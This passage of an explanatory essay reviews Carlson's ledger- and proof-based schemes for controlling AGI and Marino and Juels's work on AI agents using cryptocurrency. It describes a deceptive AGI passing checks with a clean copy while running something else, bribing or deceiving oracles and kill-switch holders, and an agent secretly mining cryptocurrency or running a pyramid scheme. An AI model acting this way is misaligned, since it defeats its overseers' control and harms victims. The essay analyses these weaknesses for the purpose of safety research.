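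Even this test shows the verifier only that the prover can tell the wallets apart, not how. A prover who recognized one by a scratch would also pass.

Carlson says that applying the method to AGI requires choosing a property to prove, finding a suitable test, describing the property in a form the test can handle, and having a good source of random numbers. One of Carlson's suggestions is to pick behaviors at random and have the AGI show that each follows from its permitted rules. Several AGIs that cannot communicate could answer the same questions, as suspects do when police question them separately.

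Random sampling does not give the same protection as the wallet test, though. A bluffer in the wallet test has a 50% chance of failing each round, while a random check of an AGI's behavior finds a danger only if it happens to sample dangerous behavior. If one behavior in a billion is catastrophic, a million random checks have about a 99.9% chance of missing it. Carlson accepts that testing may only reduce the probability of unethical behavior, "falling short of virtual certainty and not proving safety".

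### Checking the ethics module

Interactive proofs are better suited to comparing two programs. Carlson uses them in an eight-step procedure that an AGI would have to pass before it could leave the sandbox, improve itself or use restricted technology:

1. Developers produce a safe ethics module by simulation in the sandbox.
2. They store a reference copy on the ledger.
3. Every AGI of a given computational class receives the module.
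4. Changing the reference copy requires a strong level of consensus, S1.
5. Changing one AGI's own copy requires a level S2, which may be equal to S1 or lower.
6. The AGI presents its identity credentials to a smart contract.
7. The contract compares the AGI's copy with the reference copy.
8. If they match, the contract records the result, issues a declaration of conformity and grants permission. Otherwise it refuses.

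For the comparison, Carlson suggests a test that turns each program into a polynomial and evaluates both at random points. For the restricted type of program Carlson considers, two programs that behave differently will give the same value at most a third of the time, so twenty rounds would miss a difference less than once in three billion tries. The test can detect a single altered rule, but if the two copies ought to be identical, comparing their hashes would be simpler. The polynomial test is useful when someone has written the same rules differently.

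Steps 4 and 5 address the worry that values nobody can alter would preserve the mistakes of whoever wrote them. Under Carlson's scheme, society could change its shared values, but no single AGI could change them for itself. Carlson gives no figures for S1 and S2 and does not say who votes. Steps 5 and 8 also conflict, because an AGI that changed its own copy with full approval would no longer match the reference copy and would fail the later step.

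The procedure establishes that the copy of the ethics module an AGI presents matches the copy on the ledger. A deceptive AGI could present a perfect copy and run something else, unless another safeguard tied the copy to its actual decisions. (Whether today's AI systems have an ethics module to copy is a separate problem.) A match also doesn't show that the reference copy is safe. Step 1 assumes that the developers have already produced a safe module, which is most of what a safety proof would have to show.

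### Ethics as prime numbers

Carlson also proposes a way to check whether an AGI's behavior involves its ethics at all. Each type of node in a behavior tree gets its own prime number, and multiplying the primes along a path gives the path's number. In Carlson's example of a cartoon robot, a "fallback" node, which tries one option after another, gets 2. A "sequence" node, which carries out steps in order, gets 3, and the question "Is task ethical?" gets 31. The path to that question runs through one fallback node and two sequence nodes, so its number is 2 × 3 × 3 × 31 = 558.

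Every whole number above 1 has only one set of prime factors, so anyone can recover the nodes from the product. The product 558 is divisible by 31, so the path included the ethics question. If the robot goes straight from the fallback node to "wander" (43), the product is 86. That is not a multiple of 31, so the path did not include the ethics question.

However, the number shows only that the path reached the question "Is task ethical?", not how the robot answered it. A robot that always answered yes would produce the same 558. Carlson notes that multiplication also loses the order of the steps, but calls this irrelevant to the test, which only checks whether a number is prime or composite. But order matters a great deal for ethics, and a robot that acts before asking whether the task is ethical would get the same number as one that asks first.

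Carlson first describes behaviors that share no factor with the system's primes as forbidden and unsafe. A page later, Carlson says that behaviors the axioms cannot produce are "not necessarily unethical or immoral", since the axioms may just not cover them. The arithmetic therefore cannot distinguish a wicked act from one the rules just don't address.

All of this depends on having ethical axioms to encode, and Carlson concedes that "they cannot in general at present" be described precisely. Carlson also argues that if each generation proves the next one safe, safety carries forward indefinitely, but calls this a "weak proof" because the field has no precise definition of safety. The conclusion describes the 2021 methods as "necessary but not sufficient" for human safety, a more careful claim than Carlson made for the twelve measures.

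Later work on proof has the same requirement. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argued that the only sure way to control AGI is to build systems that provably meet "human-specified requirements", with AI helping to write the proofs. That help has become practical. In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) reported that AI could write programs and prove them correct in 82% of attempts in Dafny, a programming language designed for this. People still have to supply the requirements. Tegmark's team is applying the method to the messaging app Signal, whose requirements are much easier to write down than those of ethics.

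## Could it work with real ledgers and real AI, and who has taken it up?

A ledger preserves the order of its entries and exposes later changes to them. Carlson's plan also depends on whether the entries are true, whether the contracts contain mistakes, and whether AGIs use the ledger at all.

### What a ledger leaves unchecked

In the three-block example, someone at Lab B changed "10 hours" to "1 hour", and the fingerprints revealed the change. If Lab B had originally written "1 hour", every fingerprint would match and every participant would hold the same false record. A digital signature would not help, because it shows who made an entry but not whether the entry is true.

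Smart contracts have the same weakness, since they cannot access outside data on their own. Marino and Juels (2025) explain in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors of AI Harm* that the usual workaround is an "oracle", which connects a contract to outside sources such as web servers. In Carlson's plan, the contract that licenses an algorithm depends on whether the AGI passed its safety tests, and somebody has to supply the result. To get the license, an AGI could cheat on the tests or bribe whoever reports the result, without tampering with the ledger.

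An AGI might also never appear on the ledger. If a company trained one in its own data center, with its own code, and didn't apply for a license, there would be no entry to inspect and no contract that could block it. *Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Distributed Ledger Technology* comes closest to addressing this when it proposes embedding configuration items in "all non-trivial interconnected devices and algorithms", so that the hardware itself would require a license. Every important chipmaker would have to cooperate, and a single supplier of unlocked machines could defeat the scheme. The ledger would be a small part of such a system, since most of the work would go into locking the chips and inspecting the factories.

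Ledgers are more promising when the parties want to take part but don't trust one another. Carlson cites a system by Bore and colleagues that stores the specifications and audit trail of simulations on a ledger, so that researchers can check one another's work without a trusted intermediary. For example, a lab could record the pass mark for a safety test before running it, so that it couldn't quietly lower the mark afterward. A few labs could get much of the same benefit by sending one another dated copies of their records.

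Even the record is only as safe as the machines that keep it. On a ledger like Bitcoin's, where influence depends on computation, an AGI with more computing power than all the other participants combined could take control. Carlson's permissioned ledger avoids this by limiting who takes part, but some participants may still misbehave. Engineers call a fault "Byzantine" if the faulty machine may do anything, including sending different messages to different machines. The usual voting protocols for such faults need at least 3f + 1 participants to tolerate f faulty ones. With Carlson's example of 500 AGIs, the guarantee holds for up to 166 faulty ones. Carlson suggests calculating how the probability of hacking a blockchain varies with the number of AGIs needed for consensus, but does not do so.

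### The DAO theft

The best-known failure of a smart contract happened on Ethereum, the ledger that made such contracts popular. A decentralized autonomous organization (DAO) is a group that makes its decisions by voting on a ledger. In 2016, investors put about $150 million worth of ether, Ethereum's currency, into one called The DAO, planning to vote on how to invest it. That June, an attacker drained about a third of the ether.

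When an investor withdrew ether, the contract mistakenly sent the money before reducing the investor's balance. A program on the receiving end could request another withdrawal in between. If an attacker had a balance of 10 ether, the contract would send 10, still show a balance of 10, and send 10 more. After five rounds, the attacker would have 50.

Consensus did not prevent the withdrawals, because every computer on the network ran the same faulty code and got the same result. The withdrawals were valid under the contract's own terms. Similarly, if one of Carlson's licensing contracts contained a mistake, the participants would follow it and approve an AGI it was meant to block.

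In July, most of Ethereum's users adopted new software that moved the ether to a contract from which investors could reclaim it. This undid the theft's effect but left the theft in the record. A minority kept the old rules, and their ledger survives as Ethereum Classic. The two ledgers have the same history up to the split but record different owners for that ether afterward.

This "fork" shows that people can repair a bad contract if enough of them agree, which is encouraging for Carlson. But a majority of AGIs could override a good contract in the same way. If the AGIs split, as Ethereum's users did, there would be two official versions of the ethics and no obvious way to tell which was binding. The repair also took about a month, which would be far too slow for the AGIs Carlson has in mind, and it worked only because The DAO's rules kept the attacker from moving the ether elsewhere for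 several weeks.

AI agents can now look for such mistakes. Marino and Juels cite several projects from 2025 and 2026 in which agents find or exploit flaws in smart contracts, and they call the benchmarks for this promising but incomplete. This matters more for Carlson's proposal than for most uses of smart contracts, because the contracts have to hold against an AGI that programs better than the people who wrote the contracts. Nobody can patch a flaw in a contract that can't be altered. But defenders can also use AI to search for flaws before they deploy a contract, and a short contract is much easier to prove correct than an AGI.

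### Carlson's assumptions and the AI of 2026

Carlson wanted values at the root of a behavior tree, where anyone could read them. The leading AI systems of 2026 are neural networks, which learn by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, during training. They have no separate ethics module for a contract to compare with a reference copy. A developer can write down the values it wants a model to have, and a ledger could protect that text from tampering, but the text would affect the model only through training, which is an unreliable way to instill values. Marino and Juels point out that a model may fail to learn its developers' objective, or may learn unintended ones, and that the developers may not notice.

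Someone could put a behavior tree around a neural network, with a node at the top that checks whether a task is ethical. But a program still has to make that judgment, and if that program is another neural network, it has the same problem as the first.

Part of the idea would work with real ledgers and real AI. A ledger could store a fingerprint of a model's weights, and an inspector could then check that a company was running the same model that had passed its safety tests. This would show whether the model had been secretly replaced or retrained, but it would reveal nothing about the model's values.

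Licensing has become harder because anyone can download an open-weight model and run it privately, and the developer cannot take the copies back. A license that covered only closed models, whose weights stay with the developer, would not affect those copies. To limit such copies, it would also have to bind the developers of open models, including those in other countries.

Carlson expected states to take control of AI unless the field first built its own safety system. AI companies have not built a shared one. They sell access to their closed models, which is a kind of market license, but each company sets its own terms and keeps its own records. Meanwhile, states have begun to intervene. Since October 2022, for example, the US government has used export controls to restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China. These controls fall far short of seizing the technology, but they limit access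 to hardware AI developers need and don't require a blockchain.

AI is improving very fast, but not yet as fast as Carlson feared. New generations of models still come months apart, so the main argument for a blockchain is weaker for now. The argument would regain some force if AI took over most AI research and shortened the gap.

### The dispute over decentralization

Clifton, Blythman and Tulusan (2022), in *Is Decentralized AI Safer?*, make a more modest case than Carlson's for combining AI with blockchains. They worked at Algovera, which uses blockchain to fund AI projects and paid for the paper. They propose using a ledger to record code changes and model retraining, which would make an AI system easier to audit. A public record of AI accidents could also help developers learn from one another's mistakes, as such records do in aviation.

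Their case for decentralized governance starts from a 2018 protest at Google, where about 4,000 employees petitioned against the use of the company's technology in autonomous warfare, and management gave up a military contract. But the employees had no vote, so management could reverse the decision at any time, whereas the members' votes in a DAO would be binding.

Clifton and colleagues also describe how this could go wrong. Attackers could buy enough voting tokens to take over, or one person could control many accounts. Voters may also leak what they learn. If a DAO discovered a technique that might lead to AGI, it would have to tell its members before they could decide what to do with it. This is a serious problem for Carlson, who suggests letting signatories of the Asilomar AI Principles control access to critical algorithms. If all 1,273 signatories had to see an algorithm, and each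 had an independent 0.1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak would be about 72%. Adding voters makes a majority harder to corrupt but also makes a leak more likely. A small committee could examine the algorithm for everyone else, but the other voters would have to trust the committee.

Clifton and colleagues imagine an "AI DAO", an organization with no human members that sells its work, buys data and computing power with the proceeds, and is hard to shut down because it runs on a blockchain. They add that the blockchain may make no difference, since it isn't clear that people could shut down an AGI on ordinary servers either.

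Marino and Juels are much more worried. A bank can freeze an account, reverse a mistaken payment or check a customer's identity. Cryptocurrencies generally lack these controls by design, and Marino and Juels argue that this makes harm by AI agents harder to detect, stop and undo. They cite some early cases. One agent tried to tip somebody $100 in cryptocurrency but sent tokens worth $450,000. An attacker tricked another into sending away $100,000. Researchers at Alibaba found that an agent had opened hidden network connections to mine cryptocurrency, although nobody had told it to.

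Marino and Juels's main example is an agent whose owner tells it to increase its holdings however it sees fit. The agent sets up a pyramid scheme as a smart contract. The authorities may be unable to connect the contract with the agent, and even if they find the agent and switch it off, the contract can keep taking money from victims. Smart contracts could also help a harmful agent hire people, because workers who would never trust the agent may still rely on the automatic payment. Marino and Juels therefore want developers to treat access to cryptocurrency as a dangerous capability in itself.

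They concede that the technology is easier to stop than its reputation suggests. Exchanges can check identities when people convert cryptocurrency into ordinary money, and issuers of some digital currencies can freeze funds. They note that Ethereum has been rolled back at least once.

Carlson has a good reply to much of this. The plan uses permissioned ledgers, requires verified identity and has no use for anonymity, so the pyramid scheme's author would be on record. Several of the safeguards that Marino and Juels recommend also resemble Carlson's, although their text does not cite Carlson:

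| Safeguard in Marino and Juels | Closest part of Carlson's plan |
|---|---|
| Kill switches for smart contracts | Configuration items that can shut components down |
| Wallets that need several signatures | Consent from two thirds or all of an approved group |
| Limits on an agent's funds and spending | Tokens that detect suspicious requests for resources |
| Monitoring of agents' accounts | Audit trail and verified identity |

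The reply works only for agents that stay on Carlson's permissioned ledger. An AGI that failed an identity check there could still do business on a public blockchain such as Ethereum.

Carlson's aims also conflict. Carlson wants rules that nobody can corrupt, but a ledger that nobody can stop will protect a bad rule as firmly as a good one. A kill switch solves that problem, but an AGI could bribe, threaten or deceive whoever holds it. Requiring several signatures makes corruption harder and an emergency shutdown slower. Carlson would let any party to a contract stop a component, which favors quick shutdown and risks more false alarms. That may be the right choice for dangerous technology, but it gives up much of the independence from human control that attracted people to blockchains.

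### A partial parallel on Ethereum

Something like Carlson's marketplace for AI agents is now taking shape. ERC-8004, a proposed Ethereum standard from 2025, is meant to provide what Marino and Juels call a "trust layer" for agents that do business on the ledger. It has three registries. One gives each agent an identity, another collects feedback from those who have dealt with it, and the third records the results of independent checks on its work.

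The registries resemble Carlson's digital identity, the reputation effects that Carlson hopes will encourage cooperation, and the declaration of conformity. But the standard helps strangers decide whether to hire an agent, whereas Carlson wants to keep dangerous agents from getting technology and resources at all. Under the standard, an agent with a terrible reputation can still operate, and its owner can try again under a new identity. Nothing indicates that ERC-8004 draws on Carlson. Human markets have relied on identity and reputation for centuries, so the similarities could easily have arisen independently.

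### Reception

Yampolskiy and Duettmann reprinted Carlson's paper in *Artificial Superintelligence* (2020), a book on coordination and strategy in AI safety. The publisher describes the book as a "Special Issue Reprint", so the paper was included because it was already part of the journal issue. Its inclusion is therefore not a second endorsement, though the reprint made the paper easier to find.

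Carlson presented the chapter at the Foresight Institute's online salon *Artificial Superintelligence* on June 11, probably in 2020, since the announcement calls the book "recently published". Soenke Ziesche also spoke at the session, about the welfare of digital minds. Duettmann, the book's co-editor, worked at the institute.

Carlson also applied for a US patent on the plan in January 2020. The application, *System to Ensure Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Distributed Ledger Technology*, was published in December 2021 as number 2021/0397998, which does not mean that a patent was granted. Like the first preprint, its abstract lists eleven methods and leaves out game theory. A patent would fit Carlson's preference for market licensing, but it would also let the owner charge for safety measures that are supposed to be universal, or refuse to license them.

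Independent researchers appear to have written little of substance about the proposal, and most of the visible interest comes from a small circle. Yampolskiy wrote one of the lists of dangers on which Carlson based the measures, co-edited the book, and was the academic editor of Carlson's 2021 paper on interactive proofs. Omohundro had suggested smart contracts for AI safety before Carlson did. Both now edit the journal *SuperIntelligence – Robotics – Safety & Alignment* with Duettmann and Carlson, who founded it. Small research fields often work like this, and it doesn't count against the ideas, but it does mean that few outsiders have tested them in print.

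Carlson has remained active in AI safety. The University of Maine's *2nd Annual Maine AI Conference Archive* (2025) lists Carlson, as publisher of the journal, on a panel about AI security and alignment that June. Carlson also spoke in Boston about when AGI might arrive and what that would mean for human survival. The Mind First Foundation, which sponsored the event, published an abstract, apparently for this talk. It describes the ultimate goals of AGI safety technology as "Provably Compliant Systems and Guaranteed Safe World Models", which are closer to the 2021 paper on proofs than to the 2019 blockchain plan.
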